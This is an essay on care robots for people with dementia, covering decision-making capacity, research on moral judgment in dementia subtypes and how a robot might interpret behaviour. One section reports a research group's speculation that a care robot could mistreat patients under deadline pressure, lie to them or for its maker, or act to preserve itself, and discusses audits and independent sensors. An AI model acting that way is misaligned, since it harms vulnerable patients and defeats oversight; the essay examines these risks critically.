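# Care robots and people with dementia: the moral awareness a robot needs to avoid harm

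## Dementia, care robots and the idea of moral awareness

A care robot helps with a person's physical, practical or social care. Many are built for older people, some of whom have dementia. Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, thinking or social conduct that results from brain disease and interferes with independent daily life. A care robot can act wrongly even when all its motors and sensors work. It may keep pressing a person who is frightened, or carry out a request that will hurt them. It may also accept a refusal from someone who has not understood what they are refusing, or override a refusal from someone who has. Better hardware does not fix these mistakes, because they come from what the robot fails to detect about the person and about its own conduct. Moral awareness, in the modest sense that matters for care, is the ability to detect those things and act on them.

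### Dementia and the ability to decide

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. It usually affects new memories first, so a person may be able to describe their wedding but not that morning's phone call. Vascular dementia follows damage to the brain's blood supply and often slows thinking and planning before it noticeably affects memory. In dementia with Lewy bodies, which are protein deposits inside nerve cells, alertness can change from hour to hour, and many people see things that are not there. Frontotemporal dementia is rarer and often starts before the age of 65. Its behavioural variant changes personality, empathy and social conduct early, often before memory, and can also change moral judgment. Many older people have more than one of these diseases. A robot that assessed people by asking them the date would work fairly well for Alzheimer's disease but could miss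 the behavioural variant.

Clinicians usually speak of mild, moderate and advanced dementia. A woman with mild dementia still manages much of daily life. She can make tea, offer a cup to a visitor and explain that she would rather not have help, although she may boil the kettle twice or forget that she has already taken her pill. With advanced dementia she needs full-time care. She may not recognise the cup as something to drink from, and someone has to hold it to her lips. She may have no words for being thirsty or for the tea being too hot, and turning her head away may be the only way she can object.

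A dementia diagnosis, or the stage of the disease, does not determine which decisions a person can make. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also requires the person to retain the relevant information long enough to use it, and a person should not be treated as lacking capacity merely because their decision is unwise. Capacity varies with the decision because some decisions demand more than others. Someone who cannot follow the terms of a house sale may still be able to choose between soup and a sandwich, or say which daughter should visit on Sunday. Capacity also varies over time. Tiredness, an infection, a new drug or the confusion that often sets in towards evening can leave someone unable to make a decision that they could have made that morning.

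Assent and dissent are signs of agreement or refusal, in words or behaviour, from a person who may lack the capacity to give legal consent. A man who opens his mouth for a spoon assents, and one who pushes it away dissents, whether or not he could explain what is on it. Because assent doesn't require capacity, a cheerful "yes" may not amount to consent. Dissent from someone without capacity does not automatically settle what to do, since the spoon may hold a medicine he badly needs. But his dissent always matters, because he may be in pain or afraid, and forcing him would hurt him even if the medicine helped.

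### What care robots do in 2026

In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and divided the robots roughly into two overlapping categories. Physically assistive robots help by carrying, bringing and lifting, while socially assistive robots support social interaction or take part in it. The robots now in people's homes are mostly socially assistive.

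One care robot works in the apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and has dementia. Brenda looks after him and uses a motorised wheelchair. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs their robot, which they call Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine that people compare to a coat rack and that its maker, Hello Robot, sells for nearly $30,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, Robbie spends much of the day at its charging station and rolls out several times a day. It asks Brian to say yes or no to exercise, and if he says yes, its screen plays a workout for him to follow. The rest of its programme, posted on the couple's wall, includes meal and medicine reminders, an evening routine, and prompts to wash that start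 only once Brian has entered the bathroom.

Brian does all of these tasks himself, but he needs the robot to remind him. He told the newspaper that he cannot remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot had almost set him free. Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian for long. Now she goes to the shop, and she feels able to go out to a mahjong game because she believes Robbie will take care of him. She is placing a lot of trust in a list of prompts, which shows how quickly people can start to rely on a reminder service in place of a watchful person.

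Fetching is further off than the publicity suggests. A typical Stretch 4 has a telescoping gripper that can retrieve a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw, but the Los Angeles Times does not list fetching in Brian's protocol. The photographs for Associated Press' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) show a robot bringing a colleague a drink during a demonstration at the university, with an engineer operating the machine.

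Sanborn (2025), in *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, reports that the university's wider project had five families in pilot studies of about six months each. The robots run without an operator and use motion sensors, door sensors and cameras around the home. In one household, the robot suggested a walk when the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another family needed an alert for a husband with a healing hip fracture who sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the technical work, called the system a research prototype maintained by graduate students and said that every new participant brought new technical problems. In the original plan, described in the University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* (2021), the robot gives a spoken reminder when a sensor by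 the pill bottle detects that nobody has moved the bottle. After a few unsuccessful attempts, it alerts a human caregiver instead.

Barcelona's scheme is much larger, and its robots are simpler. The city bought 600 of them with European Union recovery money. Barcelona City Council's *Pilot project with 600 social robots to improve care at home* (2025) describes the intended users as elderly people in the initial stages of cognitive deterioration and dependency, many of whom may not have dementia. The robots supplement the city's telecare service. The plan in 2025 was to put 400 in private homes and 200 in residences, but Romance (2026), in *Una solución a la soledad*, a report for the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, gives 500 and 100. The number installed so far is less clear. Ara's *When they told me if I wanted to live with a robot* (2026) reported that some 500 people were living with one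 by August, but in November the Russian-language site Noticia, in *В 250 барселонских квартирах уже поселились роботы-компаньоны*, reported that robots were in 250 flats and that installation was continuing.

*Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly* (Reuters, 2026) describes Irene Veglison, 67, whose robot reminds her at nine to take her medication, announces doctor's appointments, wakes her and says goodnight. She can call a social worker through it, and its camera can be switched on remotely in an emergency. Dolors Gómez, the 76-year-old in Ara's portrait, plays memory games on the screen and can call the robot to the kitchen or the study. It does no chores, and her one complaint is that it cannot bring her a milky coffee. Romance also found a user who fibs to her robot about her exercises, a small sign that such a machine may have little information about its user.

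Every day in ordinary homes, robots therefore give reminders, run games and exercise videos, make video calls, move around a mapped flat and connect people to a human helper. Fall alarms are not yet in daily use, but they are getting closer. In February 2026 a Barcelona councillor told Reuters that the city wanted the robots to detect falls "in the future"; by December a staged fall had set off the alarm for Romance. One staged fall is weak evidence of how the alarm will perform when somebody slides slowly off a sofa.

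The other uses are experimental. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, had a robot lead cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mentally engaging activities, in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The participants completed nearly half the scheduled sessions, which the researchers consider higher than usual for therapy led by family carers, but relatives often had to help start them. Robots that detect disorientation are at an earlier stage. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) reports what carers, professionals and others think such a robot should do. Ten participants wanted it to bring in a caregiver in some situations, and one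 said it should know whether a person prefers to be told or asked. The functions that work best are therefore those that need the least knowledge of the person's state of mind.

### Moral awareness as a working ability

Moral awareness is a care robot's ability to detect that an action may wrong or harm someone and to change its behaviour in response. The robot has to recognise both how its own actions affect the person and what condition the person is in.

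One participant in the New Hampshire pilots wanted a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes before a walk, but later found it intrusive. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher on the team, told Sanborn that the reminder had begun to affect the participant's sense of independence, because he already knew that he could manage. The reminder was still accurate, but its effect on him had changed, and nothing in the published account suggests that the robot could have detected this.

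The robot Robbie waits for Brian to say yes before it plays an exercise video. It can register this assent but cannot tell whether Brian has understood the question. The difference matters little for a gentle workout, but it would matter a great deal if Robbie were asking whether he had already taken his tablets. The condition a robot must recognise is therefore more specific than a recorded diagnosis, and includes what the person understands, feels and can decide when the robot acts.

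A machine can have one half of moral awareness without the other. Barcelona's fall alarm responds to the person's state but not to anything the robot has done. A robot that stops when somebody steps into its path responds to what its own movement would do, but it stops in the same way for a nurse as for a terrified patient.

The hard part of moral awareness is knowing what to look for. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI systems, points out that a system must work out which aspects of a situation matter morally before it can apply any norm, and that there is no general method for doing so. Existing tests mostly cover the features that their designers thought of in advance. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for moral agents that run on language models, includes the ability to extract morally relevant features among its requirements.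 It gives a more optimistic picture, citing a 2024 experiment in which several chatbots beat human participants at choosing suitable behaviour in described social situations. That is real competence, but whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out the relevant facts, which a robot in a bedroom at night would have to do for itself.

None of this requires the robot to feel anything. *Just aware enough* (2026) treats awareness as a matter of degree that researchers can assess by what a system is able to do, and they can compare systems without first settling whether any of them is conscious. The philosopher James Moor had made a similar case in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and that ethics might work the same way. The comparison makes the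 care robot's task look easier than it is, because a chess program gets the whole board, whereas a care robot gets a camera image and a few words from someone who may be unable to explain what is wrong. Moor partly concedes this. He expects robots without empathy to overlook human needs, and suggests giving them a theory of those needs and of the behaviour that indicates them. He considers the lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to building ethical robots.

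Moor also devised the standard classification of ethical machines, which he published in 2006 in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* and restated a year later. Any machine whose actions have ethical consequences is an ethical impact agent, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes such judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

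The New Hampshire rule of alerting a person after a few failed reminders makes the robot an implicit agent, because the designers foresaw that a missed pill matters and wrote the response in advance. Published accounts of the two deployments describe nothing that clearly goes beyond this. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows, though, that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield tested this distinction with a laboratory robot that simulates the consequences of each possible next action, then chooses by fixed rules for minimising harm. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he classes it as an explicit agent but admits that it cannot justify its choices and calls it an "ethical zombie".

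Moral awareness does not match any single one of these classes. Moor sorts machines by how they arrive at a decision, and a robot could detect distress and back away under a very simple rule. Built-in safety relies on an engineer anticipating a harm in advance, whereas moral awareness requires the robot to detect the risk at the time. A limit on gripping force, for example, protects every hand equally without the robot detecting anything about the person. Such limits work for preventing bruises but work badly for harms that depend on the person and the moment, such as a reminder that humiliates someone or a question that frightens them. Full moral agency is more than the job needs, and whether anyone should build moral agents at all is a separate dispute.

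A robot that detects a problem is not necessarily entitled to solve it. Moor observes that a robot might be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would probably still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. Even when the robot has observed correctly, the right response may be to wait, ask again later or fetch a human being. Any encounter between a care robot and a person with dementia therefore raises the questions of what the robot had to notice and how it should respond.

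## How dementia affects moral understanding

A resident with dementia walks out of a neighbour's room carrying her handbag. He may no longer care that it belongs to someone else, or he may think it is his wife's and be taking it to her. Only the first explanation involves a loss of moral understanding, which is a person's grasp of why an act is right or wrong and how it affects others. A robot's camera in the corridor would record the same image in either case. Clinical research helps somewhat to tell these explanations apart, but less than summaries of it suggest.

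### How researchers test moral judgment

*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies. Twelve included patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, seven included people with Alzheimer's disease, and only one included people with dementia with Lewy bodies. The reviewers rated eleven studies as strong, five as moderate and one, a report on a single patient, as weak.

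Most of these studies ask patients about hypothetical stories. In a sacrificial dilemma, a person can prevent several deaths by causing one. For example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and participants say whether they would pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one man. In the footbridge version, they can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path. Researchers call a yes to either question utilitarian because it accepts a harm for the best overall result. Only a minority of healthy people would push the man. The usual explanation is that the thought of doing it with their own hands repels them. If so, a disease that weakens this feeling should make people more willing to push.

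Other tasks separate what someone meant to do from what happened. Baez, Kanske and colleagues (2016), in *Integration of Intention and Outcome for Moral Judgment in Frontotemporal Dementia*, gave 24 short stories to 21 patients with the behavioural variant and 19 healthy people. In one story, Grace puts white powder into a friend's coffee during a tour of a chemical plant. The versions differ in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it really is. The harm is accidental if she believes it is sugar and her friend dies, and attempted if she believes it is poison and her friend is fine. Participants rated her action from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible), with the text in front of them so that they did not have to remember it.

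The healthy participants were much more lenient about the accident than about the failed poisoning. The patients, as a group, rated the two about the same. They found attempted harm more permissible than the healthy participants did, and accidental harm less permissible. Baez and colleagues conclude that the patients relied too heavily on the outcome. The patients had not lost the idea of wrongdoing, because they agreed with the healthy group whenever intention and outcome matched. Their general cognitive scores did not explain the difference between the groups. But 10 of the 21 patients, who all had the same diagnosis, had overall scores that did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group.

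An earlier study, *Comparing moral judgments of patients with frontotemporal dementia and frontal stroke* (2014), found the same leniency towards attempted harm, both in the behavioural variant and after strokes in the frontal lobes. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Baez was the first author of both studies, and of five of the 17 in the review. Her group also recruited patients through a larger continuing project, so some people may have taken part more than once.

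### Weaker reactions to harm

Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, asked 13 patients and 19 healthy people about 50 scenarios. The patients gave more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas with little emotional conflict. In one of these dilemmas, a driver finds an injured hiker by the road. The hiker will probably lose his leg if he doesn't get to a hospital, but his blood would ruin the car's leather seats. The researchers score leaving him there as the utilitarian answer, but "indifferent" would be a better label, because saving the upholstery serves no greater good.

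Patients who gave more of these answers also tended to be worse at processing facial emotion. The results fit one of the researchers' hypotheses, that the disease dulls weak emotional signals before strong ones. If this is right, a patient might still be horrified by a death but not notice that he is embarrassing or frightening the woman beside him. Six more patients had agreed to take part but could not be scanned because they were agitated or uncooperative, so the study leaves out some of the people whose behaviour causes the most difficulty in care.

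Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, used a task that measures reluctance to cause harm as a number. They compared 23 patients with the behavioural variant and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. In each of 82 trials, the patient chose between more electric shocks with more money and fewer shocks with less money. The patient always got the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the patient and sometimes to another person. The model behind the task is:

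ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more the patient values the option with more of both. The weight κ stands for harm aversion. If κ is 0, only the money counts, and if κ is 1, only the shocks count. Someone offered one extra unit of money for each extra shock will accept when κ is below 0.5 and refuse when it is above.

After adjustment for age, sex and general cognition, κ was about 0.33 lower in the behavioural variant than in Alzheimer's disease when the shocks went to another person, and 0.32 lower when they went to the patient. Patients with the behavioural variant were therefore less averse to harm in general, including harm to themselves. The shocks were hypothetical, and the patients knew it. The experiment also had no healthy group, so it cannot show whether the people with Alzheimer's disease had become less averse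 to harm since their illness began.

### Whether patients lose their values

The studies in Capitani and colleagues' own table do not support their claim that patients with the behavioural variant "consistently show a utilitarian bias". In a 2021 study by Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues, 26 patients with the variant made much the same choices as 14 people with Alzheimer's disease and 22 healthy people. They differed in how they felt afterwards, with 61.5% of the patients with the variant reporting that they felt "extremely good" about their decisions in the hardest dilemmas. In an older study of 22 patients, nine refused to push the man off the footbridge. According to *Emotion regulation and decision-making in persons with dementia*, the patients willing to push him scored lower on a test of reading people's feelings from their eyes.

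*Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest challenge to the utilitarian bias. The researchers interviewed seven patients, most of them mildly impaired, and seven healthy older people for about 40 minutes each. Participants answered seven dilemmas and explained their choices. Some dilemmas involved harming one person to save others, but some tested generosity, such as whether to give blood repeatedly to keep a stranger alive. On a scale from 7 to 28, where lower scores are more utilitarian, the patients averaged 15.1 and the healthy group 15.7. Capitani and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as support for the utilitarian bias.

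The patients still expressed moral values. Three of them named kindness as the value they tried to live by, compared with one of the healthy participants. Five said they would not break rules, whereas six of the seven healthy people said they sometimes would. But the patients' feelings were unusual. They mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy group mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. One patient called giving blood a "no brainer" and said he had felt great.

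Their reasoning was also less thorough. Six of the seven changed the terms of a dilemma to avoid the conflict. One proposed sharing a medicine between two children, although in the story a shared dose would not work. Another thought it would be better to jump in front of the trolley himself.

Antoniou and colleagues make a good case against describing such patients as antisocial in outlook. Their study provides much less evidence about how patients behave, because a patient who professes kindness in a video interview may still not notice that a neighbour is afraid. In the study by Phan and colleagues, relatives and other informants reported behaviour that carried a risk of criminality for 21 of the 23 patients with the behavioural variant. The best reading of the two findings together is that many patients keep their values and their knowledge of rules, but no longer feel the harm to another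 person strongly or soon enough for it to stop them. The samples are too small to confirm this, and it will be wrong for some patients.

### Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies

People with Alzheimer's disease mostly keep their aversion to harm and their knowledge of moral norms. In 2005, Mendez and colleagues compared 26 people with Alzheimer's disease, 26 with frontotemporal dementia and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the norms and could judge impersonal dilemmas, such as the lever version of the trolley problem. Only the frontotemporal group had trouble with the quick, emotional judgments that the footbridge version calls for. Researchers often test knowledge of norms with a questionnaire that asks people to rate acts from "not wrong" to "severely wrong". *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients with frontotemporal dementia do about as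 well on it as everyone else. A robot would therefore learn very little by asking a patient whether stealing is wrong, since people with either disease could answer correctly.

In a smaller study, Fong and colleagues recorded both answers and skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, in ten patients with the behavioural variant, eleven with Alzheimer's disease and thirteen healthy people. Arousal was higher for the footbridge than for the lever in the Alzheimer's and healthy groups, but lower in the behavioural variant group. The patients with the behavioural variant were also more willing to push.

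Alzheimer's disease does affect moral judgment, though. Torralva and colleagues gave a moral judgment interview to 25 people with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people. The patients did worse, and their low scores correlated with weak abstract and visuospatial reasoning but not significantly with their behavioural symptoms. A woman with Alzheimer's disease may thus be unable to explain why she should not have taken someone's cardigan, but still be mortified to learn that she has upset its owner.

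Little is known about how dementia with Lewy bodies affects moral understanding. The one study in the review used virtual reality scenes to test seven patients with an average age of 86. They showed less emotional empathy than healthy people, had more difficulty working out what others were thinking, and responded inappropriately more often, especially when a social convention was involved. Capitani and colleagues add that some responded to other people's suffering with inappropriate or even positive emotion. They place the disease between Alzheimer's and the behavioural variant. Seven people are too few to support that ranking, and the healthy comparison group was on average eleven years younger.

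### From test answers to conduct

Findings from moral dilemmas need to be checked against research on what patients actually do, because people in care homes don't have to choose between the lives of one railway worker and five. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. On average, about 53% of patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia had shown "criminal risk behaviour", compared with about 12% of those with Alzheimer's disease. This broad category includes violence and theft, but also speeding and urinating in public, and most of the offences were minor. In Finnish police records, offending fell after diagnosis and was then generally no higher than in the general population.

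The same act can also have different causes in different diseases. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, studied Swedish patients whose diagnoses were confirmed after death. Several of those with Alzheimer's disease got into financial trouble because they forgot their bills. Patients with frontotemporal dementia spent recklessly, and some blackmailed younger relatives to cover their debts. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* cites findings by Liljegren's group that socially inappropriate behaviour was common in both diseases, occurring in 74.8% of frontotemporal patients and 56.4% of Alzheimer's patients.

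Phan and colleagues found that low aversion to harming others was associated with nonaggressive rule-breaking, such as stealing, but had no measurable relationship with aggression. This result doesn't support the common assumption that hitting is the clearest sign that a patient has stopped caring about others.

### Behaviours with more than one explanation

The robot should gather clues that favour one explanation over another. The clues in the right-hand column below are inferences from clinical findings and ordinary care, not validated tests.

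| Behaviour | Possible explanations | What a robot could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another resident's belongings | The person has mistaken the room or the object for their own, is looking for something they have lost, is acting on impulse, or does not care whose it is | Whether they have gone into the wrong room or were searching beforehand; whether they own something similar; whether they hand it back when they learn whose it is, or hide it |
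| Hitting during washing | Pain, cold or fear; not understanding why someone is undressing them; anger at rough or hurried handling | Whether the blow follows touch to one part of the body; whether they flinch, stiffen or grip first; whether it ends when the carer stops; whether they also hit people at other times |
| Sexual remarks or touching | The person takes someone for a partner, wants closeness, has lost inhibition, or does not notice the other's discomfort | What name they use; whether they approach one person or anyone nearby; whether they stop at a clear no; how the other person reacts |
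| Undressing in public | Heat, wet or uncomfortable clothes, need for a toilet, belief that it is bedtime, lost inhibition | Room temperature and time of day; tugging at a waistband or collar; whether they head for a bed or a toilet; whether they accept a blanket or dressing gown |
| Indifference to someone hurt | The person has not seen or heard it, has not understood it, is drowsy, does not know what to do, or feels little | Whether they turned towards the sound; whether their hearing aid is in; whether they respond once someone explains; whether they are just as flat about their own bad news |

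Taking other people's things is the behaviour most easily explained by memory loss. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* describes theft and traffic offences by people with Alzheimer's disease as mostly minor, and as the result of situations that overwhelm them and that they can no longer manage. Care home staff interviewed for *There is always a reason why someone is doing something* said that residents wander because they are confused about where they are, or because they want comfort or a familiar face. A resident who wanders into the wrong bedroom may well pick up what she finds there. An accusation of theft can also be mistaken. As *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* explains, a person who forgets where she put her wallet may become convinced that somebody stole it. A robot that has watched the room may know where the wallet is, which is more useful than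 guessing who might have taken it.

Timing is the best clue to why a person with dementia hits a carer. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* describes stiffening, gripping and physical aggression during personal care as meaningful communication that arises from the care itself. The model that traces behaviour to unmet needs starts from a similar idea. If a man hits out each time a carer lifts his left arm and is calm once she lets go, a painful shoulder is a much more likely explanation than a loss of conscience. A robot could notice this pattern over several mornings, whereas carers who change with every shift might not. But a camera in a bathroom is a serious intrusion, and the man would need some say in whether it is there.

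Sexual behaviour is harder to interpret, partly because observers bring their own assumptions to it. *Sexuality among elderly patients with dementia* (Santa Marinha, Nombora et al., 2022) warns that people can mistake ordinary sexual expression in old age for disinhibition. Two residents holding hands do not need a robot's attention, but some behaviour plainly needs a response. *Management of inappropriate sexual behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (McKenzie, Kwan and Sivakumar, 2021) describes a 79-year-old man who used sexual language to residents and care workers, invited residents to his room and asked them to touch him. His dementia followed a brain abscess that damaged the left frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. The women he approached needed protection whatever the cause of his behaviour, though the cause matters for his treatment.

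The evidence is weakest for undressing. Schroeter and colleagues count indecent exposure and public urination among criminal risk behaviours because they break the law, which doesn't explain why they happen. A man unbuckling his belt in a lounge may be looking for a toilet. The robot can check by offering to show him the way. This preserves his dignity if he follows, and otherwise delays calling someone by only a few seconds.

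Indifference can have causes other than lost empathy, even though it is the behaviour closest to what the laboratory studies measured. The two are easiest to confuse in the behavioural variant. Van den Stock and colleagues observe that these patients may also stay calm about losing their own jobs, which suggests a general loss of emotional reaction rather than a particular coldness towards others. In someone with Lewy body dementia, whose alertness can change by the hour, a blank response may mean only that the person is barely awake. Patients may also have feelings that their faces don't show. Those interviewed by Antoniou and colleagues described feelings when asked about them.

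### How the robot should respond

The clues will often fit two or three explanations, so the robot's first response should be acceptable under all of them. If a patient hits out, stopping and moving back is right whether he is in pain, frightened or angry. Scolding him or retaliating in any way, such as by withholding help later, is wrong in each case. Punishment would achieve nothing, because he may not remember the blow or may never have meant to hurt anyone.

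Human carers do not always manage this. *“Challenging behavior” in dementia care* describes a morning when a resident, Mrs W., hit, kicked and swore at the nurse who was getting her up. The nurse felt sympathy and spoke gently, but she believed that the washing had to be done, so she held Mrs W.'s arms more tightly and tried to work faster. An observer would see a woman object to being handled and then be handled more forcefully. A robot should never tighten its grip in response to resistance. Before letting go, it must check only whether she would fall.

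Acknowledging a patient's aggression does not require blaming the patient. In *Experience of aggressive behaviour of health professionals in home care services*, staff reported 94 aggressive incidents from the previous week, and the person who was aggressive had dementia in 54% of them. Those workers were hurt or frightened whether or not anyone meant to harm them. A robot can report that a patient struck a carer, and what was happening just before, without describing the patient as violent.

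Patients who judge by outcomes may also treat an accident as if it were deliberate. If a robot bumps the knee of a man with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, explaining that it was an accident may not help, because he may not take intention into account. It would be better for the robot to back away and get someone to look at his knee.

A care robot must protect other people from harm even before it knows why a person with dementia is endangering them. The person at risk is often another resident, who may be no better able to call for help.

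Care managers interviewed for *Elder abuse and neglect* called aggression between residents their biggest problem with abuse. Some thought that residents had to accept the risk. A robot should not learn that attitude from its surroundings. When one resident frightens or hurts another, it should call staff at once and attend to the victim. While it waits, it can try to draw the other resident away. *Treatment and Management of Sexual Disinhibition in Elderly Patients With Neurocognitive Disorders* lists distraction and redirection among its measures, along with removing triggers and meeting the need for intimacy. Measures of this sort failed with the man McKenzie and colleagues treated, and doctors turned to medication.

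People with dementia can feel very good about choices that hurt someone, so a resident's good mood is no evidence that his request is harmless. He might cheerfully ask a robot to take away a neighbour's walking frame because it is blocking the corridor. Aversion to one's own pain can weaken too, so if he asks for a scalding bath, his acceptance of the risk is not enough reason to run it. The robot has to work out who could get hurt, decline the harmful part of the request and offer something safer, such as moving the frame to where its owner can still reach it.

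None of these behaviours proves that a person lacks the capacity to make a decision. The man who made a crude remark at breakfast may fully understand what he is refusing at lunch. Baez and colleagues found no link in their patients between moral judgment and executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their actions. Good manners don't prove that a person has capacity either, since a courteous woman with Alzheimer's disease may have lost track of what she is agreeing to.

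A robot cannot diagnose the disease behind an act. A care home might have 40 residents with Alzheimer's disease and two with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. At the average rates that Schroeter and colleagues report, about five of the first group and one of the second would show criminal risk behaviour at some point. A robot that took such behaviour as a sign of frontotemporal dementia would be wrong about five times out of six. Even a correct diagnosis would not show what a particular patient understands, and Phan and colleagues warn that their task has no cutoff for judging an individual. The robot can still record what happened before and after each incident and pass the record to a clinician, who can examine a sore shoulder or ask why a patient's behaviour has changed.

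## Finding the need behind a patient's behaviour

A robot that notices a man hitting out each time someone lifts his left arm still has to work out what to do about it. *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* (Cooney, Pashami and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for finding the need behind such behaviour. The researchers, most of them at Halmstad University in Sweden, began with the history of human care. People once treated mental disorders with bloodletting, ice-water baths and holes drilled in the skull because they believed these treatments worked. They also shut patients away, partly to protect society or to spare families the burden. The researchers feared that care robots would repeat both wrongs, the first through ignorance and the second because the robots had other goals besides the patient's good.

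### Mistakes and deliberate mistreatment

Mistakes become likely when people trust a human-like robot with work it cannot yet do. The Halmstad group pointed out that researchers did not know how to compute the meaning of social signals or represent complex emotions, and this is still true in 2026. A robot cannot always make up for this by asking, because a person with dementia may not remember the answer or have the words for it.

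The idea of deliberate mistreatment was more speculative. The group took risk factors from research on violence by family caregivers and imagined a very human-like robot under similar pressure. The robot has crucial tasks to finish on time, the patient obstructs it, nobody else can help, and its emotional model lets it feel threatened. Such a robot might also lie, for example by telling a patient that her family will visit soon, or by exaggerating a treatment's success to benefit the company that sells it.

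A robot's goals can conflict with a patient's even if the robot has no feelings, and nothing published about the robots now in people's homes describes them as feeling threatened. Suppose a robot's software rewards it for washing ten residents by nine o'clock and gives no weight to distress. If a woman pulls away, the robot will treat this only as a delay and keep going, much as the nurse held Mrs W.'s arms more tightly to get the washing done. Designers can prevent this by programming the robot to suspend the deadline at any sign of dissent.

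Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* that a fluent summary can make a pain detector's wrong reading look more certain than it was. A nurse who relies on that summary is misled, even though nobody meant to deceive her.

The Halmstad group proposed reports, audits and deterrents to address deliberate mistreatment. Each robot would log its interactions on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter unnoticed. Its maker would publish a declaration describing the robot's ethics model, the tests it had undergone and any known concerns. Independent systems would also check on the robot from time to time, using sensors in the room that might reveal that a patient was cold or injured. To deter mistreatment, authorities could ban harmful algorithms and fine companies, and makers could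 limit how far a robot's values may shift as it learns. The group also suggested that a robot concerned with its own survival could have its software erased when its patient died.

The independent sensors are the best of these ideas because they don't rely on the robot's own account. A blockchain protects an entry from later changes but doesn't ensure that it was true when recorded, and the group concedes that the scheme fails if everyone involved colludes. Erasing the robot is a bad idea even by the reasoning behind it. A machine that wanted to survive would have a reason to keep its patient alive no matter what, even against her wishes, and erasing it might destroy evidence that an inquiry needed.

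### Behaviour as the expression of a need

To prevent mistakes, the Halmstad group turned to a nursing model set out by Algase, Beck and colleagues in *Need-driven dementia-compromised behavior*. In this model, wandering, calling out and aggression are expressions of unmet needs or goals. According to *Taking Another Look*, a review of how clinicians think about such behaviour, the model holds that the behaviour results from stable facts about the person combined with triggers in their surroundings. In 2005 Kovach and colleagues added that when a person can express a need only through behaviour and nobody meets it, the need persists and produces further behaviours.

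The Halmstad group's example is a patient whose agitation comes from arthritic pain. Anti-anxiety medicine may calm her for a while, but her joints still hurt. She might then start refusing to stand up, or stop coming to meals because the dining chairs are hard. Saravanan and colleagues present a similar vignette about Mrs L., an 84-year-old with moderate dementia. She resisted bathing, yelled when staff moved her and paced about, and the staff first blamed the progress of her dementia. An assessment that included her daughter's observations pointed to osteoarthritis, and a monitored pain treatment plan reduced her agitation.

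Some care staff already think this way. One interviewed for *Agitation near the end of life with dementia* said that "the person will not shout for just no reason" and that it was the staff's job to find out why. Others judged agitated residents morally. A robot built on the need-driven model would, by default, look for the reason behind the behaviour instead of judging the resident.

The best evidence for the model comes from a randomised trial in 18 Norwegian nursing homes. *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* (Habiger, Flo and colleagues, 2016) analysed 352 patients with advanced dementia and agitation. For eight weeks, doctors treated half of them for pain by a fixed protocol, with paracetamol, morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin. Agitation fell more in this group than in the group given usual care. The control group did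 not get a placebo, so extra attention may explain part of the difference. The trial also excluded patients whose main symptom was severe aggression, whom staff find hardest to help.

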